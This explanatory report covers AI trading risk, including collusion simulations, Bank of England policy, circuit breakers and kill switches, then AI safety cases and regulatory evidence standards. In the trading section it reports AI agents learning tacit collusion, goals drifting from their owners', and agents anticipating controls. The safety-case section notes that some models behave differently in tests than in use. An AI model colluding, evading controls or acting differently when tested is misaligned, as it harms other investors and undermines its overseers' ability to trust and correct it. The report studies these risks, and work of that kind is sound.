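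Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) moved the question to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated traders have private information about an asset's value. Each would like to trade heavily on it, but heavy trading moves the price and uses up the profit, so they all earn more if they all hold back. Q-learning traders learned to do this, and they did it in two different ways:

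- In calm markets, the traders treated a large price move as a sign that someone had broken ranks, and responded by trading aggressively for a while.
- In noisy markets, a trader that tried a large order and lost money through bad luck stopped trying large orders. All the traders learned the same excessive caution, without any threat of punishment.

A regulator who looks for threats or messages between firms would miss the second kind entirely.

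The programs in the shop experiment took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Half a million rounds take about six days at one per second and almost 1,400 years at one per day, so slow markets seem safe from programs that learn only from live trading. Language models may need less time. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

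These experiments show that AI traders can keep profits high in ordinary conditions, which costs other investors money but is not a tail risk. None of them simulated a crash. The results are relevant to crashes because traders who hold back make the market less liquid, so a given sale moves the price more. The simulations also had a fixed set of traders, whereas new firms can enter a real market and undercut a cartel.

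### Speed and disappearing buyers

In the example of the funds, each $10 billion of sales lowered the price by 1%. If frightened buyers leave and just $5 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, the price falls by 10.8% in total instead of 6.2%. The initial shock is the same, but the extra fall caused by forced sales triples.

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped by 0.16 percentage points and bounced back within about 12 minutes, with no news to explain it. In a joint report the next year, US officials found that the number of orders waiting to trade had shrunk before the sharpest moves. Fast automated firms kept trading but offered smaller amounts, while bank dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. These were reasonable ways for each firm to protect itself, but together they left a very large market with few buyers and sellers.

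An AI trader could make this worse if its developer trained it on calm years, since it may treat any unfamiliar pattern as a reason to stop. An AI trader could also help by continuing to buy when a person would panic. Hansen and Lee's results give some support to this possibility, but their traders had no lenders demanding money back.

The speed of each round of selling in the table matters because investors with spare cash need time to notice that the asset is cheap and buy it. They can do this if a round takes a day, but not if it takes a second. Deposits can also move quickly, even without AI agents. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, mostly by phone and computer. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank of England's concern that autonomous systems could speed up such movements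 even if each one works as intended. For example, an agent could follow its owner's wishes by moving their savings at the first sign of trouble.

### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England regards AI trading as mostly a future risk. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the whole financial system, has discussed the subject for several years. Jonathan Hall, an external FPC member, warned in May 2024 that "deep trading agents" might collude in ways that evade detection, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025, he told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

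The parliamentary committee that heard him later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in a letter published in April 2026 and said it was running simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She worried that trading agents might respond similarly to the same trigger, especially if their goals drifted from those their owners had set. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. She was more immediately worried about cyberattacks. The summary of the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also links advances in AI to cyber and operational risks.

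By November, the Bank was paying more attention to trading. Hall warned in a speech that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the FPC considered what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. According to Business Quarter, the FPC judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, and asked for safeguards to increase as agents gain authority.

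A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, supports the word "limited". Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied, of which 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80% used agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The survey describes only the firms that took part, and the number of firms using agents is a weak guide to market risk, because two large trading houses could move prices more than 80 small lenders.

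The Bank is also working on Project Logos with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. In this project, language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers study which features of the agents' design lead to herding. Breeden gave no results. Even good results would need to be interpreted cautiously because, as she noted elsewhere in the speech, some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

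**The AI share-price bubble.** In its reports, the Bank also discusses the separate risk that investors have paid too much for shares in AI companies and lent them too much money. In July, it warned that share prices could fall if investors changed their minds about AI's prospects, and that borrowing and crowded positions might amplify the fall, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). In November, it noted that the largest data-centre companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in the year, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Such a crash could happen even if every trader were human, so it wouldn't show whether AI trades safely, but supervisors could use it as the opening shock in a test of AI traders.

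### Market-wide circuit breakers

A market-wide circuit breaker halts all trading in shares after a large fall in prices. In the United States, exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13% below. If it falls 20% below, they close for the day. The first two limits do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

A trading pause gives people time to correct errors, find cash and look for bargains. Suppose trading in the funds' asset stops after the first fall of 4%, and enough buyers return that it takes $20 billion of sales to lower the price by 1%. The total fall would then be 4.9% instead of 6.2%.

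Circuit breakers can also draw selling forward, which economists call the magnet effect. An investor who must sell today has reason to hurry if

probability of a halt × cost of being locked in > cost of selling in a rush

If an investor would lose 4% by being locked in when a circuit breaker halts trading, and 0.5% by rushing to sell first, rushing is worthwhile once the probability of a halt exceeds 12.5%. Each rushed sale makes a halt more likely, so other investors reach the same threshold. Traders who use the same model would reach it at the same time. A program trained in a simulator that includes the circuit breaker could learn to sell early without anyone intending it.

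China's experience in January 2016 looks like the magnet effect. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming after the halt. On 7 January, the market closed less than half an hour after it opened, and the authorities suspended the rule that night. The small gap between the two limits probably made the rush to sell worse. Prices were also falling for other reasons, so nobody knows how far they would have dropped without the rule.

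US exchanges halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index never fell as far as the 13% limit on those days, but it closed below the 7% limit on three of them. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and found no significant magnet effect, though its members included exchanges that run the system. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) is less favourable. In its mathematical model, prices become much more volatile as they approach the limit, and the paper presents supporting evidence from market data. Whether halts leave investors better off overall in the model depends on why people trade, and halts do more good when people are speculating irrationally than when they are trying to reduce their risks. Four halts in a single crisis are too few to settle whether circuit breakers calm markets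 or make them more volatile.

### Stopping AI agents

Breeden raised the possibility of similar guardrails for AI, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She presented the idea as a question for research and offered no evidence that it would work. Three months later, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

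A switch that stops only AI agents needs a way to recognise their orders. Business Quarter notes that firms will have to establish which system began a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Unless orders were reliably labelled, an exchange would have to halt trading for everyone, as existing circuit breakers do.

Stopping the agents also removes those that are buying. Suppose AI agents place $6 billion of the $10 billion of sell orders in a falling market, and $7 billion of the $8 billion of buy orders. Switching them all off would leave $4 billion of sell orders and $1 billion of buy orders, raising the ratio of sell orders to buy orders from 1.25 to 4. A better-designed control might only block or slow the agents' sales, but an agent that expects this has the same reason to sell early as an investor who expects a halt.

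Another approach, which Breeden suggested, is to build public goals into the agents' objectives. For instance, a developer could penalise an agent during training for selling heavily into a falling market. But a fund whose agent holds back while others sell will take larger losses than they do, so few firms would add such a penalty unless their competitors had to as well. Simulated markets are a sensible place to test the penalty first, since researchers can run the same crash with and without it and vary how many firms adopt it.

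## How a safety case argues about an event nobody has seen

A hospital that wants an AI to recommend drug doses may never have seen the AI cause a fatal overdose, but the hospital still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Tests, proofs, trials and failure reports each provide part of the evidence for that decision. A safety case combines them in one structured argument, so reviewers can see which evidence supports which claim and where evidence is missing.

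The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* how other British industries followed after their own disasters, including the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion and the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire. Under this approach, the regulator sets safety goals and the operator must show how it meets them, which suits technology that changes faster than anyone can rewrite detailed rules.

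### The parts of the argument

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A usable case also needs a stated context and a record of doubts.

| Part | What it is | Example for a dosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | The AI recommends a tenfold overdose at most once in 10,000 orders |
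| Evidence | A test result or other established fact | Staff replayed 30,000 past orders and found no tenfold overdose |
| Argument | The reason the evidence supports the claim | By the rule of three, 30,000 clean orders support this limit at 95% confidence, if they represent real use |
| Context | The use and setting the claim covers | Version 4 of the software, adult inpatients, 60 listed drugs |
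| Recorded doubt | A reason the claim might be false | All the orders came from summer, and winter patients are sicker |

Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise an AI safety case framework that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. In the dosing example, the same omission would hide the assumption that the replayed orders represent real use.

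### A safety case for a dosing AI

All the figures in this example are invented. A hospital places 50,000 drug orders a year. The AI recommends a dose, a runtime guard blocks any dose above a fixed ceiling for that drug, and a pharmacist checks the rest before a nurse gives them. The top claim is that the residual risk is acceptable for adult inpatients. The hospital splits this claim by hazard:

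- A dose at least ten times too high reaches a patient.
- A dose too low to work reaches a patient.
- A normal dose is dangerous because of another drug the patient takes.
- The AI stops working and treatment comes late.

The split also depends on the claim that the list contains every serious hazard. No test can establish this, so staff have to go through each step of the work and ask what could go wrong. This step deserves close attention because, according to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), the system failures behind modern aircraft accidents came from the safety requirements themselves, and none came from a failure to check that a system met them. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

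The gravest hazard on the hospital's list is the tenfold overdose. Three protections stand between the order and the patient, and the hospital has tested each:

| Protection | Evidence | Limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 30,000 replayed orders with no tenfold overdose | Recommends one at most once in 10,000 orders |
| Guard | 300 planted overdoses, all blocked | Misses at most 1 in 100 |
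| Pharmacist | 30 planted overdoses, all caught | Misses at most 1 in 10 |

The guard could miss some overdoses because its ceiling has to allow the largest dose any patient needs. Ten times the right dose for a small, frail patient may still be below that ceiling.

If the protections fail independently, the chance that a tenfold overdose reaches a patient is at most

1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

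But the AI, the guard and the pharmacist all read drug strengths from the same table. A misplaced decimal point in that table would make a tenfold overdose look normal to all of them. The hospital has no data on such errors, so it makes an allowance for common-cause failure. It assumes that one in 100 of the AI's overdoses has a cause that also defeats the guard and the pharmacist. The residual risk is then

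1/10,000 × (1/100 + 99/100 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1.1/1,000,000

At 50,000 orders a year, that is one tenfold overdose every 18 years, compared with one every 200 years if the protections were independent. The allowance accounts for 91% of the residual risk, but it is the only figure in the calculation that isn't based on a test. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on the drug table than on the AI's accuracy.

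If the hospital has set its limit at one overdose per million orders, the case narrowly fails. A better model would barely help, because an error in the table would affect any model that uses it. If the vendor cut the AI's other overdoses by 90%, the residual risk would fall only from 1.1 to 1.01 per million.

### Claiming less for the software

The hospital can reduce the risk much further with simple dose limits in its infusion pumps, which a separate team could enter from the manufacturers' leaflets rather than the hospital's table. If the pumps stop nine in ten of the overdoses that get past the pharmacist, including those caused by the table, the residual risk falls to 0.11 per million. If the team copies the limits from the table, the pumps will miss the decimal error too.

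With the pump limits in place, the hospital could make the weaker claim that the AI recommends a tenfold overdose at most once in 1,000 orders. Supporting that claim takes 3,000 clean orders instead of 30,000. With the same allowance for table errors, one per million orders, the residual risk would be about 0.2 per million, well within the limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend that developers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guard systems that engineers can check by conventional means. Their reason is that nobody understands the internal workings of a learned model well enough to justify strong claims about it. A guard that enforces a dose limit can work without AI, but Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the approach is difficult when the guard also needs AI, for example to recognise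 other vehicles on a road.

The Sizewell B reactor has a computer-based protection system and a hard-wired backup. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a government study group's report, gives maximum failure rates of one in 1,000 demands for the computer-based system and one in 10,000 for the hard-wired one. The original target for the software was also one in 10,000, but experts had accepted the looser figure.

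The accepted figure is very cautious for a system with so much duplication. According to Betts and Welbourne (1992), in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*, each protection system has four channels and acts when two of them call for action. It therefore fails to act only if at least three channels miss the problem. If each channel missed one demand in 1,000 independently, the probability would be about

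4 × (1/1,000)³ = 4/1,000,000,000

The figure accepted for the computer-based system is 250,000 times higher than this, because voting among copies of one program does not protect against its bugs. Daly and Orme (1992) report in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* that common-cause failures, not random ones, limited the reliability engineers could claim for both systems.

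The two systems also cover different events. Hansard (1989), the record of the British parliament, describes plans for a computer-based system that protects against all faults and a second system that protects only against the more likely ones. Some invented fault frequencies show why this can be reasonable:

| Fault | How often it occurs | Protection | Unprotected faults per year |
|---|---|---|---|
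| Common | Once a year | Both systems | 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million |
| Rare | Once in 10,000 years | Computer-based system only | 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million |

The backup matters most where demands are frequent, so a hospital could set pump limits for the 20 drugs it uses every day and rely on the pharmacist for drugs it uses twice a year.

The figure for common faults assumes that the two systems fail independently. Littlewood's study group said that nobody should believe claims of extremely high reliability that assume complete independence between two software systems. Independence is more plausible for a hard-wired backup because it contains no software, but a shared sensor or a maintenance mistake could still disable both systems.

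The time needed for testing also limited the reliability anyone could claim. One simulated demand on the Sizewell B software took about five minutes. Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands would require 4,600 tests without a failure, which would take 16 days, while a claim of one in 10,000 would require 46,000 tests and 160 days. Littlewood and colleagues thought one in 10,000 was about the best testing could justify, and only at considerable expense.

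Understating software's reliability can also misdirect safety spending. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation published research on how engineers include software in risk models of whole plants. It reports that guidance is lacking on best estimates of software reliability, and that without such estimates software failures can "artificially dominate results". If a program fails once in 100,000 demands but the model assumes once in 1,000, the operator may spend money on the software when spending it on valves would prevent more accidents.

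### Narrower use, staged rollout and reasonable cost

The hospital could instead stop using the AI for the most dangerous orders. If a fifth of orders carry four-fifths of the risk, excluding them cuts the average residual risk per AI-handled order from 1.1 to about 0.3 per million. But doctors would then have to calculate the excluded doses by hand, and they make mistakes too. Excluding these orders makes patients safer overall only if doctors make fewer serious errors on them than the AI and its protections would.

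A staged rollout limits the harm if the argument is wrong. In a pilot of 3,000 orders, about three weeks' work, the hospital would expect the AI to recommend at most 0.3 tenfold overdoses. About 1% of these would reach a patient, so the chance of harm is roughly one in 300. The pilot's main benefit is that staff can check their assumptions against what the guard blocks. If the AI's error rate is within the claimed limit, there is less than a 4% chance of two or more tenfold overdoses in 3,000 orders, so two would be a good reason to stop. However, the pilot would almost certainly miss a table error that affects one order in a million.

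British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", not just to meet a limit. Engineers call this principle ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). Littlewood and colleagues explain how it works in nuclear safety. Above an upper limit, the operator cannot normally justify the risk. Just below that limit, the operator must reduce the risk further unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At lower levels of risk, the operator need only show that the cost of a further reduction would exceed the benefit.

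The pump limits would prevent, on average, about half an overdose over ten years. If half of such overdoses are fatal and the hospital values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £500,000. The pump limits cost £600,000, so they would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a hospital whose risk is close to the upper limit should still install them.

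To do this calculation, engineers must estimate, before a measure is built, how much it will reduce the risk. Littlewood and colleagues warn that such estimates can be unreliable when the risk comes from design faults. They add that engineers can often justify a cheap, simple protection without a calculation.

A safety case also needs regular review, because equipment ages and people change how they use it. In a review of Sizewell B, ONR (2025) found the operator's arrangements for reassessing its safety cases inadequate. ONR made 16 findings that required further work, and some shortfalls from an earlier review remained unresolved. Hospital software that the vendor updates every few months changes faster than a nuclear plant.

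### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on past patients' records. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, then examined its safety. They defined four hazards and counted how often the doctors in the records had made the corresponding decisions:

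| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Doctors' hazardous decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid despite adequate blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

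The original AI was rewarded only for patients who survived 90 days. Festor and colleagues retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they chose by trial and error. Out of 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original AI recommended 20,079 and the retrained AI recommended 18,929. (The doctors' counts in the table add up to slightly more, presumably because some decisions matched two hazards.)

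The retrained AI made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors, but it still averaged one per 52 decision points. These counts come from the training data, so they don't show how the AI would perform on new patients.

The comparison with doctors is hard to interpret because some of the doctors' decisions classed as hazardous were probably correct. A doctor may deliberately leave low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient, or keep blood pressure high after certain kinds of brain haemorrhage. If intensive care doctors appear to act unsafely 54% of the time in some situation, the definition of a hazardous decision probably includes many reasonable ones. Festor and colleagues did not measure whether hazardous decisions led to worse outcomes.

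A penalty in training makes the AI give a hazardous recommendation less often, but a runtime guard can block it every time. For example, a simple rule could stop the AI from recommending the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure. Two of the other hazards are failures to treat, and for those a guard could only raise an alarm. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and say the original AI Clinician was a proof of concept that nobody should use as it stands.

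### Methods from York

Festor and colleagues followed part of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS connects each hazard of the whole system to requirements for the learned component, and then to the training data, the model, its tests and its deployment. For the dosing AI, the hazard of a tenfold overdose might lead to a requirement that the training data include enough small patients with poor kidney function. Before deployment, staff would check that the hospital's records supply weights in the units the model uses. The AI Clinician study left out the data management and deployment testing parts of AMLAS, so it is not a complete safety case.

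AMLAS covers only the learned component. Habli and colleagues fit it into a larger structure called the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded", which has four parts:

- The ethics argument weighs safety against values such as fairness and privacy.
- The system argument covers the guard, the pharmacist and other protections around the AI.
- The argument for a purpose-built model follows AMLAS.
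- The argument for a general-purpose model covers its capabilities and built-in safeguards.

The ethics argument can change the conclusion of the dosing case. If frail patients receive 5% of orders but bear half the risk, their residual risk is 11 per million, ten times the average. A hospital that checked only the average could meet its limit by making other patients safer while leaving the risk to frail patients unchanged. If the safety case includes ethics, somebody has to justify that choice. But including ethics also makes the argument longer and more complicated, so mistakes are easier to overlook.

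### How far to trust the argument

A calculated risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong, the probability of failure is

P(argument is right) × claimed rate + P(argument is wrong) × rate if it is wrong

A safety case might claim that a system fails once in a billion demands. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the system would then fail once in 1,000 demands, that possibility alone contributes one failure in 100,000 demands, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. A claim of one in a million would give almost the same total, so the stronger claim makes very little difference. For the one-in-a-billion claim to mean much, the chance of a wrong argument would have to be below one in a million.

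Conservative Bayesian inference can account for doubt about what test results imply, but someone still has to judge whether the tests were valid. One response is to build the case on several separate arguments, which nuclear engineers call legs. Statistical testing might be one leg and mathematical analysis of the code another. If each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both start from the same incomplete list of hazards, a hazard missing from that list undermines both arguments.

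An independent team can also review the case, and is more likely to notice a weakness than the people who wrote it. Littlewood and colleagues point out that this review is not a second leg of the argument, because the reviewers look at largely the same evidence.

**Searching for defeaters.** Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires the support for the top claim to be "indefeasible". This means that the people writing the case have looked for doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information should overturn their conclusion. A defeater is a specific reason why the argument might fail. The writers and reviewers record each defeater in the case next to the step it threatens, and must then resolve it.

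For the dosing AI, one defeater might be that a ward records weights in pounds while the AI expects kilograms. Staff can try to refute it by checking every ward's records. If it is true, they can correct the data or exclude the ward. A doubt they cannot resolve, such as whether pharmacists check less carefully at night, stays in the case as a residual doubt, and a named manager has to decide whether to accept it.

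A simple calculation shows what such searches can achieve. Start with a 10% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and assume that a search would find the flaw 80% of the time. After one search that finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

After a second independent search, it is about 0.4%. Reaching one in a million would take eight independent searches, but eight teams with similar training would tend to overlook the same things. Searching for defeaters can therefore make a modest claim much more credible, but is unlikely to justify a claim of one in a billion.

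### Cases written to confirm

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, so they may look only for evidence that it is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people who wrote the safety case had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and they missed the fire hazard.

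Evidence for a system's safety has little value if a team would have found it even for an unsafe system. If the team picks tests that a safe system passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 90% of the time, one pass raises the probability of safety only from 50% to 51%. Many such tests together can look more persuasive than they are, especially if they all share the same weakness.

Habli and colleagues accept that a safety case can degenerate into bureaucracy, but reply that its main value is in making people think openly and continually about safety, and that the written report only records that work. This is a fair description of good practice, but it doesn't explain how a regulator can tell good practice from a well-written file. The search for defeaters is a better reply because it leaves recorded doubts that a regulator can inspect, and a case with no serious ones would itself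 be suspicious.

Critics also say there is little robust evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues concede this too, and say that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible. Better evidence would be hard to get. Major accidents are so rare that a comparison of industries with and without safety cases, like a small clinical trial, would have too few events to show a difference reliably. An industry that adopts safety cases after a disaster also usually makes many other changes at once.

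### The dispute over general-purpose AI

Since 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI developers have included safety cases in their safety policies for advanced models. Much of the research behind these cases is about whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Unlike a traditional safety case, this research is generally not tied to one setting, such as a hospital ward.

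Feakins and colleagues at York argue that this research uses the term "safety case" but too little of the method. In their view, it concentrates on the decision to release a finished model and relies on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test aircraft don't crash. They want developers to start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model.

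Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they encourage poor reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer may stop testing once it has one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms apply to badly made cases, since a proper one gathers evidence about risks throughout a system's life. That answers Bowen's objection in principle, but Greenblatt's is harder to dismiss because a company under pressure to release a model has the same motive as the Nimrod's engineers to confirm that the model is safe.

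The York proposal also has a weakness, because Littlewood found little data linking development methods to reliability in use. Records of careful development can help reviewers find hazards that tests would miss, but they cannot replace the tests.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues identify three features of general-purpose AI that make traditional safety cases hard to apply. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. Many tasks have no agreed right answer, so evaluators often settle for showing that the AI is no worse than the people or systems it replaces, even if nobody has established how safe those are. The organisation using a model may not control when its supplier changes it.

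When a hospital builds its dosing tool on a general-purpose model, the model's supplier cannot write the hospital's safety case, because it doesn't know the patients, the drug table or the pumps. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think that whoever builds the application must analyse its hazards, and that the supplier should ask which general claims about the model would most help those builders. They also criticise safety policies that rely on adjusting the model itself, which they say "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

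An unannounced update would invalidate the evidence about the AI, because the hospital's claim covers only version 4. The hospital could ask the supplier to keep that version available and to give notice before withdrawing it. The pump limits would also reduce the number of stored orders staff need to replay on each new version from 30,000 to 3,000.

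## What regulators accept as evidence

A hospital, grid operator or bank that is satisfied with its own safety case must also satisfy its regulators. Medical regulators mostly examine a product before it goes on sale. Grid regulators ask whether the whole network would survive a fault, and bank supervisors look at how a bank manages its models. As of December 2026, none of the rules described here sets a maximum failure rate for an AI system, though some set one for the plant or network it operates in.

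### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI medical devices, about 96% of them through a route called 510(k), after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the old one and must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

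The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft that does not bind manufacturers, allows the older device to be one without AI if the usual conditions are met, according to the copy published by the consultancy Innolitics. The law also does not always require a trial on patients. The FDA has drafted separate guidance on when a 510(k) application may need clinical data, for example when laboratory tests cannot establish whether two devices are equivalent.

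Comparing a device with an earlier one reveals little about rare failures. If a new scan reader and its predecessor each make no dangerous errors on 500 test scans, the new reader could still, by the rule of three, make such errors on up to 0.6% of scans, or about 440 times a year at a hospital that reads 73,000 scans annually. Losses too small for the tests to detect can also accumulate. If each new device misses 10% more tumours than its predecessor, the miss rate almost doubles after seven generations.

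Researchers at the University of Bern and elsewhere examined the public evidence for all 903 devices then on the FDA's AI list. They concluded that gaps in this evidence make it hard to predict how the devices will perform over time and in wider use, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff. They added that a device validated in one country may do worse on patients in another.

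**Changes after clearance.** A manufacturer normally needs a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), manufacturers of AI devices can instead seek authorisation for planned changes in advance. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still need an application.

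A plan might let a vendor retrain its scan reader on images from new scanners if each version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of 1,000 scans. That test would detect a serious drop in ordinary performance, but 1,000 scans are too few to show that a failure expected once in 10,000 scans has stayed that rare. Showing that would take about 30,000 scans without that failure for each version.

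An industry petition asked the FDA to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review and let manufacturers decide what monitoring each product needed after sale, based on its risk. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA refused, partly because the petition gave it no way to evaluate individual monitoring plans. Most of the more than 45 public comments also opposed the exemption. The refusal was reasonable because the FDA learns little from failure reports after a sale.

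### Safety cases in the English health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) requires a clinical safety case from both the manufacturer of a software product, under standard DCB0129, and the organisation that installs it, under DCB0160. Each must appoint a clinician as safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a report arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must update these records when the software or its use changes.

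The guidance includes an example grid that combines five grades of severity with five of likelihood. "Very low" likelihood means a negligible or nearly negligible possibility. Even at that likelihood, a harm that could kill several patients scores 3 out of 5, which means the organisation should still try to reduce it. But because the grid describes likelihoods in words, two safety officers can disagree about what counts as negligible.

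They may disagree even when they use the same figures. The hospital in the dosing example expected one tenfold overdose every 18 years, which its safety officer could fairly call very unlikely. If 500 hospitals bought the product, its manufacturer would expect more than 27 such overdoses a year across all of them. A manufacturer that grades likelihood per hospital, as its customers do, will badly understate the hazard.

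The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs a test scheme called the AI Airlock to research what evidence regulators should ask for. Manufacturers, NHS staff and the agency work together on products that existing rules handle poorly, such as a language model that answers staff questions from clinical guidelines. Taking part does not earn a product approval.

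### Power grids

North American grid standards set requirements for the network's performance but few for the tools operators use to achieve it. Planners must show that the grid survives certain listed losses, whether a person or a neural network chose the generator settings. They must also study some extreme events, including the loss of two power stations to a cyberattack. The grid does not have to survive these events, but if a study predicts a cascade, planners must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful. A faulty AI controller that affected many generators would fit better among the extreme events than among the losses of a single component.

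Other standards limit AI indirectly. One requires control rooms to staff their real-time positions with certified operators. Another requires utilities to check that security controls still work with certain changes to their most important computer systems, so a new version of a forecasting model could pass while giving much worse forecasts. None of these standards contains a requirement specific to AI.

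In a November 2024 white paper on real-time operations, NERC took the position that the human operator should have the final say. A white paper has no legal force, and the position suits slow decisions better than fast ones. An operator can reject a poor demand forecast for tomorrow, but nobody could have approved each step during the 24 seconds in which Spain's grid collapsed in 2025.

Utilities must report events such as an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts for 15 minutes, or a control centre being completely unable to monitor the grid for half an hour. They don't have to report when an operator spots and rejects dangerous advice from an AI, although such near misses would give the earliest warning.

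One regional standard does use a probability. In an area that includes parts of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic, planners must calculate how much reserve generating capacity would limit shortages to about one day in ten years. The standard covers shortages of generation, not failures of control software. It also counts a shortage of 100 megawatts the same as one of 10,000 megawatts.

### Nuclear power

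Nuclear regulators are the strictest of those considered here. In September 2024, the Canadian, UK and US regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. Under these principles, the care required depends on how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts, and designers are expected to apply existing safety engineering before relying on anything new. The principles don't specify a failure rate that an AI must meet.

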